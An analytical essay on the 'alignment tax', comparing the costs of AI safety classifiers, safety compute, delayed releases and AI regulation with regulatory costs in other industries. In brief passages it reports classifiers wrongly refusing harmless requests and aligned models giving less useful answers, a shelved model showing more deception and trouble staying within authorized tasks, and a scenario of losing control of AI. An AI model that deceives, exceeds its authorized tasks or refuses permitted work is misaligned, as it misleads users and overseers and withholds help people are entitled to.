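Yoon and colleagues calculated the alignment tax for English and five other languages. In most of the other languages, the tax was higher than in English, and in many, safety training also gave less protection from harmful answers. Qwen3 had a low tax in some languages, but only because its safety training had little effect in them.

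Refusals explained most of the loss in usefulness on the hardest set of prompts but little of it on the other two. Often both models answered, but the aligned model gave less practical detail or covered less of the subject. A developer that counts only refusals will therefore underestimate how much safety training reduces a model's usefulness to its users.

The measure shows how often the aligned answer is worse, but not by how much. It also covers only prompts that researchers chose because they sound dangerous, and such prompts make up a small part of what people ask. The effect on an average customer is probably much smaller, though it could be serious for a nurse asking about overdoses or a security engineer asking about software flaws.

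### The cost of running safeguards

Developers also use separate programs, called classifiers, to check requests and answers while a model is in use. Classifiers leave the model unchanged, but they add compute to every request and sometimes block harmless ones. Anthropic has published figures on both effects for two versions of its system. The figures for the first version are from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), and those for the second are from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) and Anthropic's announcement of it.

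| | First version | Successor |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Wrongly refused, per million requests | 3,800 | 500 |

The successor is cheaper mostly because it checks requests in two stages. A very light check screens all traffic, and only suspicious exchanges go to a more expensive classifier. Both refusal rates come from real traffic, where nearly all requests are harmless, so they are not comparable with rates on prompts that researchers chose because they sound dangerous.

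The effect on a developer's budget depends on how much of its compute serves customers. Suppose that share is 27% and the classifiers check all customer traffic. The first version would raise the developer's total compute by 6.4%, and the successor by about 0.3%. The increase shrank by a factor of more than twenty in about a year, so estimating a safeguard's running cost from its first version can be very misleading.

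Some safeguards give a less capable answer instead of refusing. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The resulting loss in capability is a performance tax that falls only on a few kinds of request.

### What developers spend on safety

The best available figure for spending is Anthropic's estimate that safety work used about 6% of its compute for AI research and development from July 13 to 20, 2026 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Research and development compute excludes the compute used to serve customers, so safety's share of all compute was lower.

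Anthropic's financial filing helps convert the figure to other bases. Drawing on the filing, Gan (2026) reports in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026. The other 73% or more went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan also cites an estimate that put the research and development share at about 60% in 2025.

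In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You put the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's revenue that quarter was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. The table assumes that the 6% held for the whole quarter and that a unit of compute cost the same in every use.

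| Base | If 60% of compute is for R&D | If 73% is for R&D |
|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | 6% | 6% |
| All compute | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Revenue | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| Adjusted operating profit | 19% | 24% |

On these assumptions, Anthropic spent $360 million to $440 million on safety compute in three months. Even if all of its compute had been for research and development, it would have spent $600 million on safety compute, or 3.6% of revenue. These amounts exclude safety researchers' salaries, which could add a good deal.

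One week is a small sample, and Anthropic chose both the week and the definition of safety work. It said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it planned to give outside evaluators access to its systems to monitor such figures. Anthropic also presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so its share may not be typical of other developers.

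The definition of safety work matters because much of the work, such as improving ways to detect a model's mistakes, makes a model both safer and more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, proposed a definition for agreements that would limit how much compute companies spend on making AI more capable. They would rather count some safety work as capability work than let a company relabel capability work as safety. A company that wants to look responsible has an incentive to count work that serves both purposes as safety, so two honest accounts of the same compute could give very different shares for safety.

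Financial filings may not fully show a company's priorities. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down how much Anthropic was willing to pay for safety to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

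For other developers, the evidence is older or less direct. Leike guessed that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. He thought most of this cost did not depend on the size of the model, so the same work would have cost only 0.5% to 2% as much as developing a model ten times as expensive. But he expected developers to spend more on aligning larger models, because more would be at stake.

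Companies' publications are another indirect measure. *How much of AI labs research is safety* used an AI model to sort the titles of blog posts and papers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The share about safety fell steadily at Anthropic, which could mean that the company shifted its effort to other work, or only that it began to publish more about its products. Publications are a poor guide to spending because a paper that took two people a month counts as much as one that took a large team a year.

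### Pledges, proposals and assumptions

Three other percentages often appear in discussions of safety spending, but none of them measures what a company spent. Gan describes all three:

| Figure | Base | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Compute OpenAI had secured by 2023 | A pledge for work on aligning superintelligent AI over four years |
| At least one third | AI research and development budgets | A 2024 proposal by Bengio and colleagues, covering safety and ethical use |
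| 5% | All of a developer's compute | An assumption in Gan's own model |

OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had in 2023, so the pledge becomes a smaller share of its total compute as that total grows. If a company's compute triples every year, a fifth of its initial compute is 2.2% of what it has two years later.

Bengio and colleagues' proposal for one third would be a large change. If Anthropic raised safety's share of its research and development compute from 6% to 33% without changing the total, the compute left for other research and development would fall by 29%. This is only a rough comparison, because the proposal applies to the whole budget, including salaries, and not just to compute.

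Starting from his figure of 5%, Gan asks who should give up compute if safety work expands. In his main example, raising the share to about 15% by taking compute from customers means they lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during a period of rapid AI progress. If the compute comes from capability research instead, customers lose less at first but wait longer for better models.

### Delay

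A developer can also lose money by delaying a model's release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests. Reuters reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), it said that its stricter safety requirements were slowing releases.

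OpenAI has not said what the decision cost, but Anthropic's growth gives a rough idea of how large such a cost could be. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 13% a month. If a one-month delay set all of this growth back by a month, revenue would be about 12% lower, a loss of roughly $2 billion a quarter for as long as the company stayed a month behind.

That is more than four times what the company seems to have spent on safety compute, but it is too high an estimate of the loss from delaying one model, because customers keep paying for existing models and much of the growth would have happened without a new one. If the delayed model accounted for a fifth of the growth, the loss would be about $400 million a quarter, similar to the spending on safety compute.

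The alignment tax would be only the additional delay caused by standards stricter than customers would demand. Even a company that cared only about profit might have held back a model that deceives its users or exceeds its instructions, because such a model is a bad product.

Routine safety work also takes time. Leike reported that OpenAI took about nine months to turn a trained GPT-3 into an aligned model. By the time he wrote, the company could do the same work in three months by reusing data and software. He warned that this improvement might not last, because models whose work is too hard for people to check will need new methods.

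Safety research can delay later models too, if it uses compute that would have gone to improving them. In Gan's model, an AI developer takes 18 months to get from a system that automates programming to one that outperforms the best human experts. Moving one percentage point of its compute out of capability research adds about three days, and moving about nine points adds five weeks. These figures depend on his assumption that a given percentage cut in compute slows research by a smaller percentage.

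### The cost of complying with AI laws

Governments have begun to require some safety work, and that part is a compliance cost in the ordinary sense. The best-known estimates concern the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants. In its 2021 proposal for the law, the European Commission considered an average high-risk system that cost €170,000:

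| Cost | Amount | Share of the system's price |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the requirements | €6,000–7,000 | 3.5–4.1% |
| Having compliance verified | €3,000–7,500 | 1.8–4.4% |
| Human oversight, paid by the system's user | €5,000–8,000 a year | 2.9–4.7% a year |

A seller would therefore pay 5% to 9% of the system's price. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, estimated a much higher cost in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). It calculated that a small company with revenue of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk system, or 4% of its revenue and 40% of its profit. Most of this would go on setting up a formal quality management system, which many companies already have.

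Both figures are forecasts from before the law was final. They also provide little information about the companies that build the most capable models, because the 2021 proposal had no separate requirements for general-purpose AI.

American state laws target those companies more directly. California and New York require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the U.S.?* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, asked several AI models to read New York's bill as a compliance officer would and estimate the work involved. Their estimates for a company's first year ranged from roughly 1,100 to 2,800 hours.

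At $150 an hour, 2,800 hours would cost $420,000. That would be less than 0.1% of revenue for a company just above $500 million in yearly revenue, the threshold above which California's law counts a developer as large. The estimate is weak evidence because it comes from AI models rather than companies' records. It also covers mainly paperwork. If a law led a developer to hold back a model for a month, the lost sales could cost far more.

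## How alignment taxes compare with regulatory costs

An alignment tax can be extra compute on every request, compute diverted from research, weaker answers or a delayed release. To compare these with the costs of a smokestack filter or a minimum wage, we can express running costs as a share of revenue and diverted compute as months of delay.

### Running costs as a share of revenue

If answering customers' requests costs a developer 40% of its revenue, a safeguard that adds 5% to that cost takes another 2% of revenue. The share varies a lot between developers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of 2026, or about 15% of its $16.28 billion revenue. OpenAI had a gross margin of 39% in the first quarter, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7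 billion in Q1*, so delivering its services cost 61% of revenue.

The table shows what percentage of revenue a safeguard would take at each of these shares. The 1% and 23.7% rows use the overheads of Anthropic's newer and older classifiers.

| Added running cost | Anthropic, 15 per 100 | Illustration, 40 per 100 | OpenAI, 61 per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 5% | 0.7 | 2.0 | 3.1 |
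| 23.7% | 3.5 | 9.5 | 14.5 |

American manufacturers spent 0.44% of shipments on running pollution controls in 2005, and the ten industries with the highest abatement costs spent about 3%. A 5% overhead would put Anthropic a little above the average manufacturer and OpenAI level with those ten industries. This comparison probably overstates the two companies' burden somewhat, because the cost of delivering a service also includes non-computing costs such as customer support.

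### Compute as months of delay

Researchers measure progress in AI partly by "effective compute". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from a research group that tracks trends in the field, defines this as the compute used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms and data. Suppose effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, and an aligned model needs 1 + t times as much of it as an unaligned model of the same ability. The developer then has to wait until its effective compute has grown by that factor:

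months of delay = 12 × ln(1 + t) / ln(g)

If g is 3, a 10% tax causes a delay of about one month, but most current estimates of g are higher. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from investment and 3 times from algorithms, and round the result down to 10. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute at 5 times a year and in algorithmic efficiency at 2 to 6 times, which implies a g of 10 to 30. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) also gives 5 for training compute. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's post on software progress, offers a personal best guess that it grows 10 times a year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Multiplying Epoch AI's 5 by Ho's best guess of 10 implies a g of 50.

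Multiplying the two rates may overstate g, because some software gains appear only when developers also use more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measured, on a logarithmic scale, to such scale-dependent changes. If all software progress depended on scale, a developer that gave up compute would fall behind only as fast as compute grows, so g would be 5.

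| Yearly growth (g) | What it assumes | 10% tax | 100% tax | 900% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Better algorithms only | 1.0 months | 7.6 months | 25 months |
| 5 | More training compute only | 0.7 months | 5.2 months | 17 months |
| 10 | Genewein and colleagues' estimate | 0.5 months | 3.6 months | 12 months |
| 50 | Epoch AI's figure for compute, Ho's guess for software | 0.3 months | 2.1 months | 7 months |

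A g of 10 seems a reasonable working figure because it is at the cautious end of recent estimates and close to what remains after allowing for scale. At that rate, a 10% tax causes a delay of about 15 days.

The formula also applies to compute that a developer diverts to safety. Anthropic uses 6% of its research and development compute for safety, which leaves 94% for other work. To do as much other work as before, it would need 1/0.94 times the compute, which is a tax of 6.4% and a delay of about ten days. Gan uses a different model, and in his main scenario, halving the compute for capability research slows that research to 71% of its original pace rather than 50%. On his assumptions, a 6% cut delays the end of an 18-month period of rapid progress by about eleven days, which is close to the formula's result.

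Some safety work takes a fixed amount of calendar time. This delay is equivalent to a compute tax of t = g^(months/12) − 1, where g is the factor by which effective compute grows each year. The three months that OpenAI once needed to align a trained model are equivalent to a compute tax of 32% if g is 3, 78% if g is 10 and 166% if g is 50. Faster progress therefore raises the compute tax equivalent to a given delay, though it also shortens the delay equivalent to a given compute tax. In an older industry, a plant that sits idle for a year costs its owner about 7% of its price in capital charges, while an AI developer that stands still for a year may end up with a tenth of its rivals' effective compute.

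### Cost differences between leading models

Customers already accept price differences much larger than most measured alignment taxes. The figures in the next table come from *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models. They compare coding agents, which are AI systems that carry out programming tasks on their own.

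| Model | Developer | Coding score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 58 | $15.47 |

If a safeguard added 5% to the price of Neon, a task would cost 34 cents more. Opus already costs $5.75 more per task than Neon, a difference about 17 times as large. Neon's price would have to rise by 84% to match Opus's and by 126% to match Fable's.

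Costs vary even more among cheaper models. The programmer Simon Willison describes a chart on his blog in which the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash costs about 3 cents per task. He notes that several models with similar or lower scores cost ten times as much. The models that score higher cost between 40 cents and $3.

This resembles the argument that wages outweigh abatement costs. A buyer who pays twice the going price for a model must have reasons other than price, and a difference of a few percent will seldom change that buyer's decision. Prices also change quickly. Google charged 25% less per token (the small units of text that models read and write) for Neon than its standard price for Gemini 4 Carbon, which it had introduced three weeks earlier.

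The comparison has the same weakness as the argument about wages. Customers who pay more for Opus may do so because it suits their work better, and if that advantage is worth just under $5.75 a task to some of them, a small price change would make them leave. How many would leave depends on how many are close to indifferent, which a list of prices can't show. Google may also have set a low price to win customers, so the spread in prices does not prove that its model is cheaper to run.

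Lost ability probably matters more than added cost, since customers pay so much extra for the strongest models. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many tests, has risen by 14 points a year. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. That two-point gap equals about seven weeks of progress. If g is 10, a 10% compute tax sets a developer back about half a month, or 0.6 points. That would have reduced OpenAI's lead by less than a third, but it could decide which model ranks first when two are nearly tied.

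### Whether a lead compounds

A 15-day delay matters little if the developer stays just 15 days behind. It could matter a great deal if AI systems take over AI research, because the leader would then use its better model to improve faster. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's financial filing to mean that "closing the loop" in this way is the company's core business plan, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

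Suppose one developer reaches the same stages as another half a month later. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, the leader has 1.1 times as much as the trailing developer. If growth speeds up to tenfold each month, the same lag gives the leader 3.2 times as much, and at tenfold each week, about 150 times as much. An alignment tax that continues through this period would also slow the trailing developer's improvement, so the lag would grow.

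It is uncertain whether growth would speed up like this. Epoch AI describes a measure of how well extra research effort turns into software progress. Automated research keeps accelerating if this measure is above 1, but the acceleration fades if it is below 1, and existing estimates fall on both sides. Another Epoch AI report argues that progress could hit a limit even with millions of automated researchers, because it is difficult to divide up their work and recombine the results.

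Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models the extreme case, a race in which the winner gains decisive power and the loser gets almost nothing. If the prize is worth $1 trillion and a short delay lowers a developer's chance of winning from 50% to 45%, the delay costs it $50 billion on average. In Tan's model, the risk of catastrophe does not make either side wait, because both suffer if a badly aligned system causes a disaster, whichever of them built it. The size of the disaster therefore does not affect the choice between going first and going second. Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm, or sharing the prize so that second place is worth having.

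So far, AI developers' leads have not lasted. In early September 2026, Google's best model ranked tenth on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Fortune's *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (2026). Eight weeks later, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). However, only selected users could try it, and Artificial Analysis may have revised the index in between. Three weeks after that, models from Anthropic and OpenAI were ahead of Google's again.

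Followers also have an easier task than leaders, because they can copy what already works. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates that the compute needed to match an existing level of ability halves every two months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could match today's best model in about seven months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a slower central estimate of about a sixfold drop a year, at which catching up would take about 15 months.

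This is evidence against leads compounding in the present market, but Google is one of the richest companies in the world, and we can infer little about smaller developers from its recovery. The evidence also comes from a time when people still directed most AI research. Epoch AI found one sign of change in the code for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which Codex's contributors completed very demanding tasks rose from about 2% to 8% in a year.

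### How fast customers switch

A factory owner has to build another factory to escape a rule, but a business that buys access to an AI model can often change suppliers by editing a few lines of its software. Because switching is so easy, *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market. Its example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less, but it cautions that the three products also differed in other ways.

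Contracts do little to stop customers from leaving. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, and Kahn reports that many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. The company has been offering discounts for multi-year commitments. In June it had about $10.8 billion in remaining contracted revenue, or about two months of revenue at the following quarter's pace.

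Revenue shows how quickly the market can shift. The table combines figures from The Decoder and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). Anthropic's revenue for the first two quarters is calculated from its growth rates.

| 2026 | OpenAI, $ billions | Anthropic, $ billions | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 5.7 | 4.7 | 55% |
| Second quarter | 6.7 | 11.5 | 37% |
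| Third quarter | 10.0 | 17.0 | 37% |

OpenAI's share fell by 18 points in a single quarter, whereas Mexican battery recyclers took about five years to more than triple their value added after the American lead limit changed. Anthropic counts all sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own part of some of them, but this difference affects the levels more than the change from one quarter to the next.

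These figures support the claim that customers move quickly, but not that they leave to avoid alignment taxes. OpenAI's revenue still grew by 18% in the second quarter, so Anthropic mostly won new spending rather than existing customers. Anthropic also gained share while spending perhaps 2% to 3% of its revenue on safety compute. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI regained momentum in the third quarter with new models and aggressive price cuts. Even so, OpenAI's share of the two companies' combined revenue barely changed.

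An estimate of how AI customers respond to price would help settle the matter. If they responded as strongly as the foreign customers of Hungarian exporters, a developer that alone bore a cost of 2% of revenue and passed it on would lose about 7% of its sales. If every rival had the same cost, prices would rise together and customers could not switch to a cheaper developer. This is one reason why Anthropic, on Mowshowitz's reading, will slow its development only if the whole industry does.

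### Developers that make losses

Measuring costs as a share of profit showed most clearly which firms a rule could push into a loss, but it doesn't work for a developer that is already losing money. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion, a margin of −109%. An alignment tax of 2% of revenue would have cost it $200 million, or −1.8% of profit, a figure with no useful meaning.

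Whether Anthropic made a profit depends on what the company counts. Dina gives an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the same quarter, higher than the 11% reported in October, but an operating loss of $567 million before adjustments. The estimated $360 million to $440 million of safety compute is 14% to 17% of the adjusted profit and equal to most of the unadjusted loss.

Gross profit, which is revenue minus the cost of delivering the service, is a more stable base for comparison. A 5% rise in running costs would reduce Anthropic's gross profit by about 0.9% at its margin in the first half of the year, and OpenAI's by 8% at its margin in the first quarter.

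For a company that relies on investors' money, an extra cost can also be measured by how much sooner the money would run out. OpenAI held more than $73 billion in cash and securities, according to The Decoder, and used up $3.7 billion in the first quarter. At that rate the money would last nearly five years. An extra cost of 2% of revenue would shorten this by less than two months. Investors could lose patience much sooner, but that depends more on growth than on a cost of this size.

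Anthropic's spending on safety compute exceeds both of OSHA's screening levels, 1% of revenue and 10% of profit, so it isn't trivial by the usual regulatory standards. But Anthropic chose to spend this, and its revenue grew by 47% in the same quarter.

### Costs that nobody has paid yet

Measured alignment taxes also have a survivor bias, because they come mostly from methods that developers adopted, and developers adopt methods they can afford. Suppose a company considers five safeguards that would add 1%, 2%, 5%, 40% and 100% to its running costs, and adopts the first three. Someone who later surveys its safeguards will find an average overhead of 2.7%, while the average of all five is 29.6%.

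When a rule closes a plant, someone suffers a loss that the survey doesn't count. But a safeguard that a developer rejects costs nobody anything, so the low figure is accurate for what the company spends today and unreliable only as a forecast. Alignment is cheap if the three cheap safeguards are enough, but a future model may need one of the expensive ones to be safe, and no company's accounts have ever included that cost.

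Leike expected something like this, since current methods depend on people being able to judge a model's answers. One scenario in Gan's model assumes, rather than estimates, a 75% chance of losing control of AI. Diverting compute worth 11.5% of customers' services to safety research lowers that chance only to 51%, so in that scenario making the risk small would take far more than developers now spend on it.

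Even a very large tax can be acceptable if it applies to a small amount of work. Leike gives the example of AI systems that do alignment research for each new model. If this research would normally make up 1% of the model's development cost, and using well-aligned systems makes it eleven times as expensive, it still costs only 11%. He thought a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable here, because these systems do not compete for customers. The danger is that each generation's tax adds to the next. By contrast, if a model sold in the market needed ten times as much effective compute, and effective compute grew tenfold a year (a g of 10), the model would be delayed by a year, long enough for rivals to release several models.

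Forecasts of high costs deserve some suspicion too. Complying with the vinyl chloride limit cost about a quarter of what was forecast, and Anthropic's classifiers soon became far cheaper to run. But both had a known target, which was a gas concentration for vinyl chloride and a set of requests to block for the classifiers. Nobody can yet specify what requirements a system far more capable than people would have to meet to be safe, so engineers have no cost estimate to correct.

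### Alignment that pays for itself

Some alignment work adds more to a model's value than it costs. Leike noted that models without it are hard to use, since they continue a text instead of trying to help. He thought most of OpenAI's customers would have preferred InstructGPT to an unaligned model of similar size, even if the unaligned model had used much more compute on each answer.

Michael Porter made the same kind of claim about environmental rules, and the same reply applies. A firm that can profit from a change doesn't need a rule, or a concern for safety, to make it. Training models to follow instructions therefore belongs in the baseline, and its benefits do not offset the cost of anything else. The tax is the cost of work that customers would not pay for, such as searching for faults that appear only in rare conditions, or protecting people who never use the product.

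As businesses give AI agents access to their files and bank accounts, they have more reason to pay for a model that stays within its instructions. Some of what now counts as alignment tax would then become ordinary spending on product quality. Cotton mills similarly installed cleaner machines partly because those machines also made better cloth.

### Whether developers would move

Studies that apply the methods of pollution haven research to AI rules are hard to find, and so are confirmed cases of a leading developer moving abroad to escape one. The rules are new, and the paperwork they require is cheap. The upper estimate for the work required by New York's bill was $420,000. If a developer paid that every year for twenty years, the present value would be about $4.8 million, less than it might cost to move a few hundred employees.

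A much stricter rule could change this. If safety requirements delayed models enough to cost a developer $400 million a quarter, escaping them would be worth about $18 billion over the same period. Whether moving would save that much depends on what the rule covers. The EU's AI Act applies to systems sold in the EU wherever their developer is based, so a company that left Europe would still have to comply to sell there. Cement makers that leave face a similar limit, because the EU puts a carbon charge on imports. A rule on where companies may train models would be easier to escape by moving.

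AI developers can relocate more easily in some respects because their product crosses borders instantly and they rent much of their computing power. But data centers are large, expensive plants. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data center takes about two years to build, and Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future purchases of cloud computing, much of which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. In American trade data, expensive plants were the strongest obstacle to relocation. Relocation would therefore probably show up first in where companies build new data centers, as it did with new factories under the Clean Air Act.

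Leading developers also cluster around San Francisco, where they share a pool of skilled researchers. If this cluster behaves as in Feddersen's model, the fact that developers haven't relocated under today's mild rules is poor evidence that they would stay under strict ones.

Business could move abroad faster through customers switching models than through companies relocating. If one country imposed a costly safety rule on its own developers but not on foreign models, buyers could send their next request to a foreign model, and Willison's chart includes cheap Chinese ones. This would be a relocation effect like the one trade economists found in American imports, but it could happen within a quarter.
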